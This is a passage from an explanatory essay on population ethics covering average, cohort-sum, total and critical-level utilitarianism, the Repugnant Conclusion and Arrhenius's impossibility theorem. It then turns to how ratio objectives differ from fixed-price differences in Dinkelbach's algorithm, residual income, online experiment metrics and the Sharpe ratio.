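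Gustafsson and Spears consider this stronger than the older objections because the usual replies don't work against it. Nobody in the example has negative welfare, so it doesn't matter whether negative welfare exists. Ann's life is the same in both prospects, so a defender can't say that some relevant fact about her has changed. They also rely on a modest principle, that one prospect is better than another if it is better for each affected person, provided that all those people are certain to exist and that nobody else's outcome differs in any state. "Better for" here means stochastic dominance, so B is better for Bob because it gives him at least as good a chance as A of reaching any given level of welfare, and a better chance of reaching some. Average utilitarianism would still rank A above B if B also raised Ann's welfare from 1 to 2, since the expected average would be only 3.25 in B,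 compared with 4 in A.

*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) mentions that an egalitarian might prefer A because it leaves Ann and Bob equal in the state where both exist. An average utilitarian can't give this reply, because they think that in that state Ann at 1 and Bob at 9 is better than both at 1.

### Adding up the averages of birth cohorts

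Grill's repair is aimed at the Egyptology objection. Instead of averaging over everyone who ever lives, we group people by the year of their birth, average lifetime welfare within each group and add the averages:

V = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

Here a₁ is the average lifetime welfare of people born in the first year, and so on. The ancient Egyptians' welfare appears only in the terms for the years they were born, which nothing we do now can change, so it no longer affects whether a new child makes things better.

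Grouping people by year of death instead of year of birth would bring back the early-death objection. Suppose one person dies in year 1 with a lifetime welfare of 10, and two others die in year 2 with 90 each. The yearly averages are 10 and 90, for a sum of 100. If one of the people with 90 dies a year earlier and so loses 10 points, the averages become 45 and 90, and the sum rises to 135. Grouping by year of birth avoids this because a death can't change when anyone was born.

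Unlike the ordinary average, the sum also gives value to humanity's survival. A thousand generations at 50 have the same average as one generation at 50, but their sum of averages is a thousand times as large. However, a sum over time has its own version of the Repugnant Conclusion. On Grill's figures, five million years at an excellent 1,000 are worth the same as five billion years at a barely positive 1. Grill is willing to accept this, and suggests that anyone who isn't could give extra weight to high averages.

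Grouping people by birth year and summing each group's average welfare creates a more technical problem. If 100 people with welfare 100 are born in year 1, nobody in year 2, and another 100 people with welfare 100 in year 3, the sum is 200. If one birth moves from year 1 to year 2, the sum becomes 300. Grill smooths this out with a 31-year moving average, but the example still suggests that changing when people are born can raise the score without making anyone better off.

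### Everyone worse off, and a higher score

Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) reply in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that the repair excludes only the Egyptians of the past. If a woman in ancient Mesoamerica is deciding whether to have a child, the child's birth cohort includes Egyptians of her own day, although she has no way of knowing that they exist. If animals count, the cohort also includes the fish born that year, and parents expecting a happy child might want to avoid a year when cicadas hatch, because the child would have more effect on the average of a smaller cohort. According to special relativity, whether two distant births happen in the same year can depend on how fast the observer is moving, so the ranking could too.

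Grill admits that part of the discomfort behind the Egyptology objection remains. But Tarsney and colleagues consider another problem decisive. They compare two outcomes with the same three people, i, j and k:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Person i | 11, born in period 2 | 10, born in period 2 |
| Person j | 21, born in period 1 | 20, born in period 2 |
| Person k | 31, born in period 1 | 30, born in period 1 |
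| Average for period 1 | 26 | 30 |
| Average for period 2 | 11 | 15 |
| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |

Everyone is worse off by 1 in outcome B, yet the sum of averages is higher by 8. The ordinary average falls from 21 to 20 and the total from 63 to 60, so the average view and the total view both correctly rank B as worse.

Splitting the change into two steps shows where the 8 points come from. Moving j's birth to period 2, with everyone's welfare unchanged, makes the averages 31 and 16 and raises the sum from 37 to 47, although no one benefits. Taking 1 from each person then lowers both averages by 1 and the sum to 45. Because the move added 10 points, each person could lose any amount less than 5 and the score would still be higher than at the start.

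A defender might say that a person born at another time would be a different person, so somebody else replaces j in outcome B. Tarsney and colleagues answer that this hardly helps, since the new person is worse off than j would have been, and the other two people are worse off too. Grill could argue instead that how each generation fares as a group matters, and that good lives are better spread across generations than concentrated in one. But the gap between the two generations is 15 points in both outcomes, so the change doesn't make them more equal. Tarsney and colleagues also deny that a birth cohort has interests apart from those of its members.

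The sum of averages also doesn't fully capture the intuition that led Grill to propose it, which is that one more unexceptional future life adds nothing. Tarsney and colleagues point out that such a life adds nothing only if its welfare exactly equals the cohort's average. A life slightly above that average makes the world better, and one slightly below makes it worse. The dispute also matters outside philosophy, because climate economists often compare policies by adding up the average welfare in each period.

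### Stage migration in cancer statistics

Person j's move is an instance of the Will Rogers phenomenon described earlier. It is also called the Okie paradox, after Rogers's joke that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. In medicine it is called stage migration. *Will Rogers revisited* credits Feinstein with first proposing, in 1985, that it could explain differences in cancer survival. According to *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race*, Feinstein and colleagues found that lung cancer patients from 1977 survived longer at each stage than an earlier group, and concluded that the improvement was a statistical artefact.

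Suppose 100 patients are diagnosed with early cancer. Eighty of them are correctly diagnosed and have an 80 percent chance of surviving five years, but the other 20 have an undetected spread and a 50 percent chance, so expected survival in the group is 74 percent. Another 100 patients are diagnosed with late cancer and have a 30 percent chance. A better scan then moves the 20 patients to the late group, which raises expected survival to 80 percent in the early group and about 33 percent in the late group. If the new diagnosis doesn't change anyone's treatment, expected survival across all 200 patients stays at 52 percent.

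When doctors adopted a new staging system for oesophageal cancer, 11.9 percent of patients changed stage, according to *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer*. The change artificially altered survival rates in the early stages but not in the late ones, so in practice reclassifying patients doesn't always raise survival rates in both groups.

It can be hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from regrouping. *Real-world use of PSMA imaging in metastatic castration-sensitive prostate cancer* reports that use of a more sensitive scan rose from 8 percent in 2016 to 62 percent in 2021. The scan causes stage migration because it finds metastases that older methods miss. Median survival was 78.3 months for patients who had the new scan and 40.0 months for those who had only conventional imaging. But doctors had followed the first group for less time, and 69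 percent of its survival times were still incomplete, so the 38-month gap doesn't measure the effect of stage migration. In *Will Rogers revisited*, a study of 3,592 patients with colorectal cancer, the link between survival and the number of lymph nodes examined also appeared in the population as a whole. Moving patients between stages can't produce that pattern, so something else must have contributed.

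*Using relative survival measures for cross-sectional and longitudinal benchmarks of countries* notes that stage migration doesn't affect overall survival, so doctors can check for it by pooling the stages. Pooling the birth cohorts in Grill's sum would also work, but it would produce the ordinary average, which includes the ancient Egyptians in the denominator again. The other way to stop people from moving between groups is to give each person their own group. Each group's average is then that person's welfare, and the sum of averages becomes the total view, as Tarsney and colleagues note.

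## Total and critical-level utilitarianism

If each person counts as a group of one, a life's contribution to the score depends only on how good that life is. Supporters of the total view see this as its main advantage. The drawback is that the total can rise just by adding people, however little well-being each person has.

### Sidgwick's rule for population

In the nineteenth century, Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* took up a question utilitarians had largely overlooked, which is how many people there should be. Sidgwick assumed that people's lives contain more pleasure than pain on average. If the population could grow without lowering that average, utilitarians should want it to be as large as possible. If growth does lower the average, they should weigh the happiness of the extra people against what everyone else loses. The population should therefore grow until the number of people multiplied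 by their average happiness is greatest. Sidgwick thought economists of Malthus's school often assumed that growth should stop where average happiness is highest.

Suppose land on an island is scarce, so each of its N inhabitants has a welfare of 12 − N. A sixth person has a welfare of 6 and lowers the welfare of the other five by a point each, so the total rises from 35 to 36. A seventh would have a welfare of 5 and lower the welfare of the other six by a point each, so the total would fall back to 35. The best population is six people with a welfare of 6 each on the total view and one person with a welfare of 11 on the average view.

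Sidgwick admits that such exactness looks absurd when nobody can measure happiness precisely, but he replies that even a rough calculation should approximate the right one.

### Separability

The main argument for adding up welfare is separability. Under this principle, if some people exist and are equally well off whichever option we choose, neither their welfare nor their number should affect how we rank the options. The average view violates separability, which is why, on that view, whether a couple should have a child can depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were.

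*The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) adapts a case of Parfit's in which the choice that maximizes average welfare depends on how well off a dead person was. A parent has a disabled child whose lifetime welfare will be 0 without extra resources. If the parent spends the resources on this child, the parent will have welfare 6 and the child 5. If the parent has a second child and spends the resources on that child instead, the parent will have 6, the first child 0 and the second 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who died long ago. If Euclid's welfare was 4, the average is 5 with one child and 4 with two. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so having the second child gives the higher average.

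Their other example is about colonists who settle a distant planet and lose all contact with Earth, so neither group can affect the other. It seems odd that the colonists should need to know how many people live on Earth, or how happy they are, before deciding what is best for the colony. They couldn't find out anyway, and we are in much the same position with the distant past.

An egalitarian may reject separability, thinking that a life's contribution depends partly on how it compares with other lives, including those we can't affect. The total view also conflicts with many people's intuitions about the parent, as Blackorby and colleagues note. It ranks having the second child higher, by 12 to 11, whatever Euclid's life was like.

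### From separability to a sum

Blackorby and colleagues combine separability with four other axioms:

- If nobody is worse off and someone is better off, a population of the same people is better.
- Small changes in welfare never cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
- It doesn't matter who has which level of welfare.
- Every population has a critical level, meaning a level of welfare at which one more life would make things neither better nor worse.

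Separability requires the critical level to be the same for every population. If adding a life at welfare level c, without affecting anyone else, leaves one population exactly as good as before, then it must do the same for any other population, because under separability the number and welfare of the unaffected people can't change the comparison.

This lets us compare groups of different sizes. To compare three people with five, add two lives at level c to the smaller group, which changes nothing, and then compare two groups of five. If we rank groups of equal size by total welfare, the comparison is between

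w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + 2c and v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅

where the w's are welfare levels in the first group and the v's are those in the second. Subtracting 5c from both sides leaves the sum of (w − c) for the three and the sum of (v − c) for the five. So the value of any population is

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

This is the critical-level view, and setting c to 0 gives the total view. The five axioms also allow a slightly wider family of views, in which a fixed function first transforms each person's welfare, for example to give more weight to people who are badly off.

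Separability therefore supports adding up some quantity across people, but the total view requires two further claims, that a point of welfare counts equally whoever receives it and that any life with welfare above zero makes the world better. Supporters of a positive critical level reject the second claim.

### What a total rewards

On the total view, adding a person is an improvement if their welfare, minus any losses to other people, is above zero, even if it is below the current average. This removes the incentive to shrink the population. In the five-user service, dropping anyone who gets some benefit lowers the score, so an optimizer can't raise it by cutting such users until only the happiest is left.

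It has a reason to do the opposite. The five users have a total benefit of 30, while 301 users with a benefit of 0.1 each have a total of 30.1. An optimizer that can easily recruit users who barely benefit could let the service get much worse for everyone and still increase the total. In ethics, *Population Ethics* points out that the total view also ranks creating a new person at 100 above raising an existing person from 1 to 100, because the first adds 100 points and the second 99. It also notes that the total view needn't favour the largest possible population in practice. On a crowded planet, as on the island, adding one more person can make the others lose more than that person gains.

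The total is also sensitive to mistakes about where zero lies. Suppose we create 100 million people, believing that each will have a welfare of 1, but each actually has a welfare of −1. We will have lowered the total by 100 million points while recording a gain of the same size.

### Parfit's route to the Repugnant Conclusion

The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion directly, because anything over 100 million lives at 1 outweighs a million lives at 100. Parfit's more troubling discovery was that we can get there without assuming the total view. The argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, starts with a population A in which everyone has an excellent life. Its steps look harmless:

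1. Suppose A has 100 people at 100. Add another 100 people at 60, without affecting anyone already there. Call the result A+. Adding worthwhile lives that harm nobody doesn't seem to make things worse.
2. Now give all 200 people a welfare of 82, and call this B. The average in A+ was 80, so B has a higher average, a higher total and perfect equality. It seems better than A+.
3. If B is better than A+, and A+ is no worse than A, then B seems better than A.

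Repeating the steps with the same proportions doubles the population each time and multiplies everyone's welfare by 0.82. After 23 rounds, welfare is about 1 and the population is more than eight million times its original size.

The third step has a gap. It assumes that A and B are comparable, but Parfit thought that A+ might be neither better than A, nor worse, nor equally good. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) closes the gap by making the original people slightly better off when the new ones arrive, so that A+ is better than A. The table shows Huemer's three populations. Its last column applies the critical-level view, discussed below, with c set at 5.

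| Population | Average | Total (millions) | Critical-level score (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 million at 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| A+: 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 | 2 | 200 | −300 |
| Z: 100 million at 3 | 3 | 300 | −200 |

All three measures rank Z above A+, so the dispute is about the move from A to A+. The original million people gain from it, and the other 99 million are glad to be alive. Huemer argues that a change everyone would welcome out of self-interest must be an improvement. This principle is inconsistent with both the average and critical-level views.

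### Accepting the conclusion

Huemer therefore accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and tries to explain why it seems so wrong. We may imagine living in each world ourselves, and so consider the quality of the lives but not their number. We are bad at picturing large numbers, and a billion feels much like a million. We also underestimate how small amounts add up. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, if folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, and most people guess far less. Finally, we may mistake a life at welfare level 2 for one at −1.

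These explanations weaken the intuition without showing that it is false. The last one gives a practical reason for caution, because people who can't tell a life at 2 from one at −1 shouldn't be confident about creating millions of such lives. Tännsjö (2020) argues in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* that the intuition counts as evidence against total theories only if every instance of the conclusion seems repugnant, and that some instances do not.

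A weaker position has wider support. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion*, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 co-authors agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They don't endorse the conclusion or the total view, and their reasons differ. Some distrust the intuition. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning, or point out that no real choice involves unlimited populations, so rival theories may recommend the same policies. Late in life, Parfit came to think it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments just because their conclusions were implausible.

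### A threshold for each life

Critical-level utilitarianism can avoid the conclusion by subtracting a fixed amount, c, from the welfare of each life. If c is 5, a life at 3 contributes −2, so no number of such lives can outrank a million people at 100. In the island example, growth stops at four people when c is 4, compared with one under the average view and six under the total view. Setting c above 1 also reverses the verdict on the parent with the disabled child, because 11 − 2c then exceeds 12 − 3c.

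A critical level leaves the optimizer with an incentive to enlarge the population, but only with lives above that level. With c = 5, lives at 5.01 contribute 0.01 each, so more than 9.5 billion of them outrank a million lives at 100. How bad this is depends on how good a life at 5 is. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the resulting difficulty in choosing c, which has to be high enough to exclude lives barely worth living but low enough not to count clearly good lives as a loss.

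A positive c also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, as the average view does. With c at 5, adding one person at −10 scores −15, while adding ten people at 3 scores 10 × (3 − 5), or −20. On the critical-level view, adding the one bad life is therefore better than adding the ten good ones. Huemer derives a stronger version, in which a world of tormented people is better than a large enough world of people with lives barely worth living. With c still at 5, a million people at −100 score −105 million, and 27 million people at 1 score −108 million.

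*Population Ethics* suggests that "sadistic" is a misleading name for this implication of the critical-level view. The critical-level view never counts adding a bad life as an improvement, whereas the average view does when the existing people are even worse off. If the critical-level view is mistaken here, the mistake is counting the addition of some good lives as a loss.

### The defence by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson

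Blackorby and colleagues accept the Sadistic Conclusion to keep separability, and give two reasons why it isn't so bad. The first is that the critical-level view ranks good lives above bad ones when the groups are the same size, so ten people at 3 are better than ten at −10. The ranking flips only if we keep adding people to the first group, and on this view each addition makes things worse. That shows the view is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks extra lives at 3 make things better.

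Their second reason is that we should choose the best available option. If some option has an average above c, it beats any option whose average is below c, so we would never have to choose between the populations in the Sadistic Conclusion.

This defence works for their definition, which compares a whole population of bad lives with a larger population of good ones. It is weaker for the more common definition, which concerns additions to an existing population. Suppose 100 people are at 50, and we must add either one person at −10 or ten at 3. With c = 5, the critical-level view prefers adding the bad life, even though the average stays above 45 either way. The problem arises only when we must choose one of these additions, because the view would recommend adding nobody if we could.

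Changing the formula doesn't seem to help much. Blackorby and colleagues construct a hybrid that uses the critical-level formula when average welfare is above c, average welfare when it is between 0 and c, and total welfare when the average is below 0. This avoids both conclusions on their definitions, but it gives up separability, so the parent's choice can depend on Euclid's welfare. With c at 2, the parent should help the first child if Euclid's welfare was 10, but have a second child if it was −14. Blackorby and colleagues prefer the plain critical-level view because it avoids this dependence.

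Another compromise, the variable-value view, multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that rises at first and then levels off. It behaves like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) proves that a large class of such rules, including critical-level ones, can't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without implying the Sadistic one. The proof assumes only that inequalities within a given group become negligible as the population around it grows. The critical-level view, for example, avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if c is positive and the Sadistic one only if c is 0.

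### Critical ranges

Some philosophers replace the single threshold with a range. Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, defines such views as holding that adding a life above the range improves a population, while adding a life within it makes the new population incommensurable with the old one, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *The structure of critical sets*, trace this incomparability to the difficulty of saying what makes a life valuable and of comparing different people's welfare.

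One way to apply a range is to call one population better than another only if it scores higher at every c in the range. Take a range from 0 to 5. When c is 0, one person at −10 scores −10 and ten people at 3 score 30. When c is 5, the scores are −15 and −20. The ranking reverses, so the bad life no longer counts as better, and the view avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. But the ten good lives don't count as better either. Similarly, the view avoids ranking Huemer's Z above A, but it can't rank A above Z, which is what most people who find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant wanted.

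Ranges also give strange results when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose we can either create one person at 2, or toss a coin and create two people at 3 if it's heads and nobody if it's tails. The expected score is 2 − c for creating the one person and 3 − c for the coin toss, so the coin toss is better for every c. Yet with a range from 0 to 5, neither of its outcomes is better than creating one person at 2. This violates an axiom called Negative Dominance, which says that one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than some outcome of the other. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social…* (2024) derives a set of critical levels from axioms about choice under risk, and shows that adding Negative Dominance reduces the set to a single level. A defender of ranges who ranks gambles by expected score therefore has to reject that axiom.

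### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

These trade-offs are instances of a general result. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) proves that no ranking of populations can meet five conditions at once. None of the conditions directly requires a theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, so accepting that conclusion isn't enough to avoid the impossibility. The ranking must be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. It may leave some populations incomparable.

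| Condition | What it requires, informally | Views that give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better | None of those discussed here |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | Raising enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones can make up for a slight loss to one person | Views on which gains to the well-off can't offset another person's suffering |
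| Non-Elitism | Raising enough worse-off people to just below one better-off person's level can make up for lowering that person slightly to join them | Views that give most weight to the best-off |
| Weak Non-Sadism | Some number of bad lives is bad enough that adding any number of good lives instead is at least as good | Average, critical-level and critical-range views |
| Weak Quality Addition | Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones | Total and critical-range views |

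The proof uses a sequence of five populations, each at least as good as the next. Levels 1, 2 and 3 are the three lowest levels at which life is worth living.

1. A vast population at levels 1 and 2.
2. A population of the same size with some excellent lives and everyone else at level 1. By Non-Elitism, the first population is at least as good.
3. The same excellent lives, with some terrible lives in place of those at level 1. By Weak Non-Sadism, the second population is at least as good.
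4. Fewer excellent lives, with everyone else at level 3. By General Non-Extreme Priority, the third population is at least as good, because it has enough extra excellent lives to make up for the terrible ones.
5. A population the size of the first, all at level 3. By Weak Quality Addition, together with General Non-Extreme Priority, the fourth population is at least as good.

By transitivity, the first population is at least as good as the fifth. But everyone in the fifth is better off than everyone in the first, so Egalitarian Dominance ranks the fifth higher, which is a contradiction.

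The total view breaks the chain by violating Weak Quality Addition. A population of a million people at 100 has a total of 100 million. A population with a million people at −100 and 200 million at 1 has the same total, and adding one more person at 1 makes it better than the first. Enough barely good lives can outweigh the suffering of any number of people, however badly they suffer. Arrhenius calls this the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and it is harder to accept than the original Repugnant Conclusion because some people in the larger population have terrible lives. A critical-level view with c above the level of these barely good lives avoids it but violates Weak Non-Sadism. A critical range violates both conditions, because each requires one option to be at least as good as another and the range often makes the options incomparable.

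Ted Sider's rule, which Bossert and colleagues describe, illustrates a possible consequence of giving up Non-Elitism. When all lives are good, the rule orders people from best off to worst off, counts the first person's welfare in full, and gives each later person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. If that fraction is one half, two people at 10 and 2 score 11, while two people at 7 score 10.5. The second pair ranks lower despite having a higher average, a higher total and perfect equality. Huemer notes that Sider apparently rejected the rule for this reason.

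The philosopher Knutsson sees no problem in a theory that violates General Non-Extreme Priority, one of the five conditions, because he considers it immoral to let gains for people who are already well off offset someone else's suffering. Others would give up transitivity, which breaks the chain of comparisons without rejecting any one of them. Arrhenius replies that a similar result about what we ought to choose holds without transitivity, and that it leaves us in situations where every available action is wrong. Better measurement wouldn't help, because the theorem holds even if we know everyone's welfare exactly.

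## Charging a fixed price for the denominator

The critical-level view deducts the same amount, c, for every life, so its score is total welfare minus c times the number of people. Accountants use this formula with capital in place of people, and some exam boards use it when they deduct part of a mark for each wrong answer. The general method replaces the ratio N/D with the difference N − pD, where p is a fixed price for each unit of the denominator. Some value of p always makes the difference pick the same option as the ratio, so whether the method helps depends on where p comes from.

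### The price inside a ratio

Take an optimizer that has to choose one of three options.

| Option | N | D | N/D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Medium | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| Large | 24 | 16 | 1.5 |

The small option has the highest ratio and the large one has the highest total, but the medium option is best at any price per unit of the denominator between about 0.86 and 1.6. Going from small to medium adds 8 to the numerator and 5 units to the denominator, which is worthwhile if the price is below 1.6. Going from medium to large adds only 6 to the numerator and 7 units to the denominator, which is worthwhile if the price is below 6/7, or about 0.86.

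At every price above 1.6 the small option is best, as it is on the ratio. In other examples the crossing point will be somewhere else, but one price works every time. Call the highest attainable ratio r*. No option has a ratio above r*, so N/D ≤ r* for all of them. If D is always positive, we can multiply both sides by it and get

N − r*D ≤ 0

The two sides are equal only for an option whose ratio is r*, so the options with the highest ratio are exactly the ones that maximise N − pD when p equals r*. In the example, r* is 2.5 and the three scores are 0, −4.5 and −16.

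So a ratio objective implicitly charges for the denominator, at a price equal to the best available ratio. That price doesn't depend on what a unit of the denominator actually costs. Suppose a unit costs 1, which makes the medium option best, with a score of 9. If a tiny option with N = 4 and D = 1 is added, its ratio is 4, so an optimizer that maximises the ratio will switch to it and score only 3. The new option raises the implicit price from 2.5 to 4, although a unit still costs 1.

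### Dinkelbach's algorithm

Nobody knows r* before solving the problem. Dinkelbach's *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming* (1967) gives a way to find it. Start with some price, choose the option with the highest N − pD, and use that option's ratio as the next price. Stop when the highest score is zero. In *Energy-Efficient Power Control* (2015), which is about wireless networks, the starting price is zero, so the first step simply maximises the total. On the three options this gives:

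| Price | Small | Medium | Large | Best option | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18 | 24 | Large | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0 | Medium | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −8 | Small | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 0 | −4.5 | −16 | Small | Stop |

The ratio rises at every step until it reaches r*. If p is below r*, the option with the best ratio scores above zero, so the highest-scoring option must too. Its N − pD is then positive, which means its N/D is above p. Ma, Liu and Xia (2025) prove this in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* and note that starting with p above r* does no harm. At a price of 5, every option scores below zero, but the small one scores highest, so its ratio, 2.5, becomes the next price.

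The method needs the true best option at each step, as *Global Optimization of Mixed-Integer Bound-Constrained Quadratic Fractional Problems* (2026) points out. If a search considered only the large option at a price of 1.5, it would find a score of zero and stop with a ratio of 1.5.

Dinkelbach relied on a theorem Jagannathan had published a year earlier, and extended a method Isbell and Marlow used in 1956 for ratios of linear functions. Chen, Zheng and Xia (2025), in *Accelerated Dinkelbach Method*, describe Dinkelbach's method as a form of Newton's method, which finds where a curve crosses zero by following its tangents. Here the curve plots the highest attainable score against the price, and it falls as the price rises. Schaible's *Fractional Programming. II, On Dinkelbach's Algorithm* (1976) shows that convergence is often quadratic near the answer, so each step roughly doubles the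 number of correct digits.

In reinforcement learning, Uribe Muriel and colleagues use a similar approach to maximise reward per unit of cost. They fix a price for each unit of cost, solve the resulting ordinary problem of maximising total reward with any standard method, and then change the price. They choose each new price to minimise the worst-case range of remaining possible answers.

These methods lead to the best ratio, which suits engineers who want it but may not suit an organisation that keeps resetting its standard to its own latest average. Matsui, Saruwatari and Shigeno (1992), in *An Analysis of Dinkelbach's Algorithm for 0-1 Fractional Programming Problems*, study ratios in which each unit is either in both sums or in neither, as in the five-user service. Each user adds 1 to the denominator, so at price p the service gains by keeping anyone whose benefit is above p. At a price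 of zero it keeps all five users, whose average benefit is 6. If it then raises the price to 6, it keeps only the users with benefits of 10 and 8, whose average is 9. At a price of 9 it keeps only the user with a benefit of 10. Had the price stayed at 1, the service would have kept everyone.

### Residual income

The fix is to set p outside the optimization and hold it constant while the optimizer acts. It should equal the opportunity cost of a unit of the denominator, which is what that unit would return in its best other use. A new project is then worth taking whenever it earns more than p per unit, however high the current ratio is.

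Accountants call the resulting measure residual income, which is profit minus a charge for the capital used. For example, a division might earn 30 on capital of 100, in a company whose capital costs 10 percent a year. A new project would earn 20 on another 100.

| | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 30 | 50 |
| Capital | 100 | 200 |
| Return on investment | 30% | 25% |
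| Residual income | 20 | 30 |

The project earns 20 with capital that costs 10, so the company gains 10. A manager judged on return on investment would turn it down, while one judged on residual income or on profit alone would take it. But the manager judged on profit alone would also take a project that earned 3 on the same capital, even though it would lose the company 7 and lower residual income from 20 to 13.

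Biddle, Bowen and Wallace, in *Evidence on EVA®*, trace the idea to a 1777 book on trade and credit General Electric with coining the name in the 1950s. In the late 1980s the consulting firm Stern Stewart introduced its own version, economic value added, which more than 300 clients adopted.

### What happened when firms adopted it

A charge for capital should raise investment in some firms and lower it in others, depending on how they previously paid their managers. Accounting profit is calculated after interest on debt but without a charge for shareholders' money, so managers paid on profit face too low a price for capital and should invest less under the full charge. Managers paid on return on investment face too high a price when their return is above the cost of capital, and the charge should lead them to invest more. Solomons set out this argument in 1965, and accounting textbooks have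 repeated it since.

Wallace (1997), in *Adopting residual income-based compensation plans*, compared 40 firms that had begun paying managers on residual income with 40 that hadn't. Biddle and colleagues summarise the results. Relative to the comparison firms, the adopters reduced new investment by 21 percent, increased asset disposals by 100 percent and increased share repurchases by 112 percent per share. Their residual income rose by nearly $190 million a year on average.

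So managers seem to have responded, but mostly by shrinking the business, which is also what people complain about when managers chase return on investment. Whether shareholders gained depends on whether the assets managers sold and the projects they dropped were earning less than the cost of capital. Biddle and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't show this, since managers may have cut good projects along with bad ones.

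*How Does Residual Income Affect Investment?* (Balachandran, 2006) more usefully separates firms by the measure they had used before. Among the adopters with enough data, 67 had paid managers on earnings and 56 on return on investment. Investment did not change across the two groups combined. In the first year of the new plan, average investment fell from 8.8 to 7.6 percent of assets in firms that had used earnings and rose from 9.4 to 12.2 percent in firms that had used return on investment. After allowing for each firm's earlier trend, the gap between the groups was between 5.3 and 6.2 percentage points in five versions of the test. It was significant in all five, but only at the 10 percent level in the version that compared adopters with similar firms and the version that counted return-on-investment firms only if they had been earning more than their cost of capital.

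This also helps explain Wallace's result. Balachandran could identify the earlier measure for 30 of Wallace's 40 adopters, and 18 of those 30 had used earnings, so we should expect a fall in investment.

The evidence within each group is weaker, because the fall among the earnings firms and the rise among the others were each significant in only some versions of the analysis. Median investment rose by about one percentage point in both groups, which suggests that large changes at a minority of firms account for much of the difference in the averages. Firms also chose whether to adopt residual income, perhaps when they already expected good years, and about 60 percent of adopters used other measures in the same pay plan. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that the price of capital affects how much managers invest, but little evidence about how much shareholders benefit.

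### Linearised metrics in online experiments

Internet companies test changes by showing a new version of a service to some users and the current version to a control group. Many of the measures they compare are ratios, such as one-day retention, the share of one day's active users who come back the next day. *Variance Reduction in Ratio Metrics for Efficient Online Experiments* (Baweja, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) describes how ShareChat, an Indian social media company, handles such ratios, partly by replacing N/D with the linearised metric N − cD, where c is the control group's ratio.

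This has the same form as residual income, but it doesn't fix the problem. The table below compares two invented versions of a service with a control group of the same size. The last column replaces c with a charge of 0.1, assuming that serving an active user costs a tenth of what a returning user is worth.

| Version | Active users | Returning users | Retention | Score at c = 0.6 | Score at 0.1 |
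|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 0 | 500 |
| Broad | 1,050 | 610 | 58.1% | −20 | 505 |
| Narrow | 900 | 570 | 63.3% | 30 | 480 |

The narrow version scores higher on the linearised metric, even though 30 fewer people come back. A version beats the control on this metric exactly when it beats the control on the ratio, because N − cD equals D × (N/D − c), which is positive only when the version's ratio is above c. With a charge of 0.1, the broad version scores higher.

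The agreement is intentional. *Consistent Transformation of Ratio Metrics for Efficient Online Controlled Experiments* (2018) aims to make experiments more sensitive, not to change what companies maximise. Each user gets a score, so analysts can use the many statistical techniques that work for averages over users, as *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018) explains. Baweja and colleagues combined the linearised metric with predictions of user behaviour and got clearer results in 10 of 13 past experiments.

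If the company launches the narrow version, that version becomes the control in the next experiment and c rises to 0.633. A company that repeats this for long enough is running something like Dinkelbach's algorithm on its product, and will drift towards the version with the best ratio.

### Return per unit of volatility

Investors often judge a fund by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of those returns. The denominator stands for risk rather than an amount of capital or a number of users, but a fund manager can still change it.

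Unusually good years raise a fund's standard deviation just as bad ones do, so a manager can improve the Sharpe ratio by giving away some of the gains from good years. Suppose the safe rate is zero and a fund returns 10, 10 and 40 percent in three years. Its average return is 20 percent, its standard deviation is 14.1, and its Sharpe ratio is 1.41. If the manager gives away everything above 12 percent, investors lose 28 of the 40 percentage points earned in the best year and the average drops to 10.7 percent, but the standard deviation drops to 0.94, so the ratio rises to 11.3.

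Real managers sell the gains instead of giving them away, using call options, which pay the buyer if the market rises above a set level. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) calculates how much this raises the Sharpe ratio without any skill at picking investments. In the paper's main example, holding a stock index gives a ratio of 0.631. Selling one kind of call option raises it to 0.731, and using options at two different levels raises it to 0.743, close to the maximum of 0.748.

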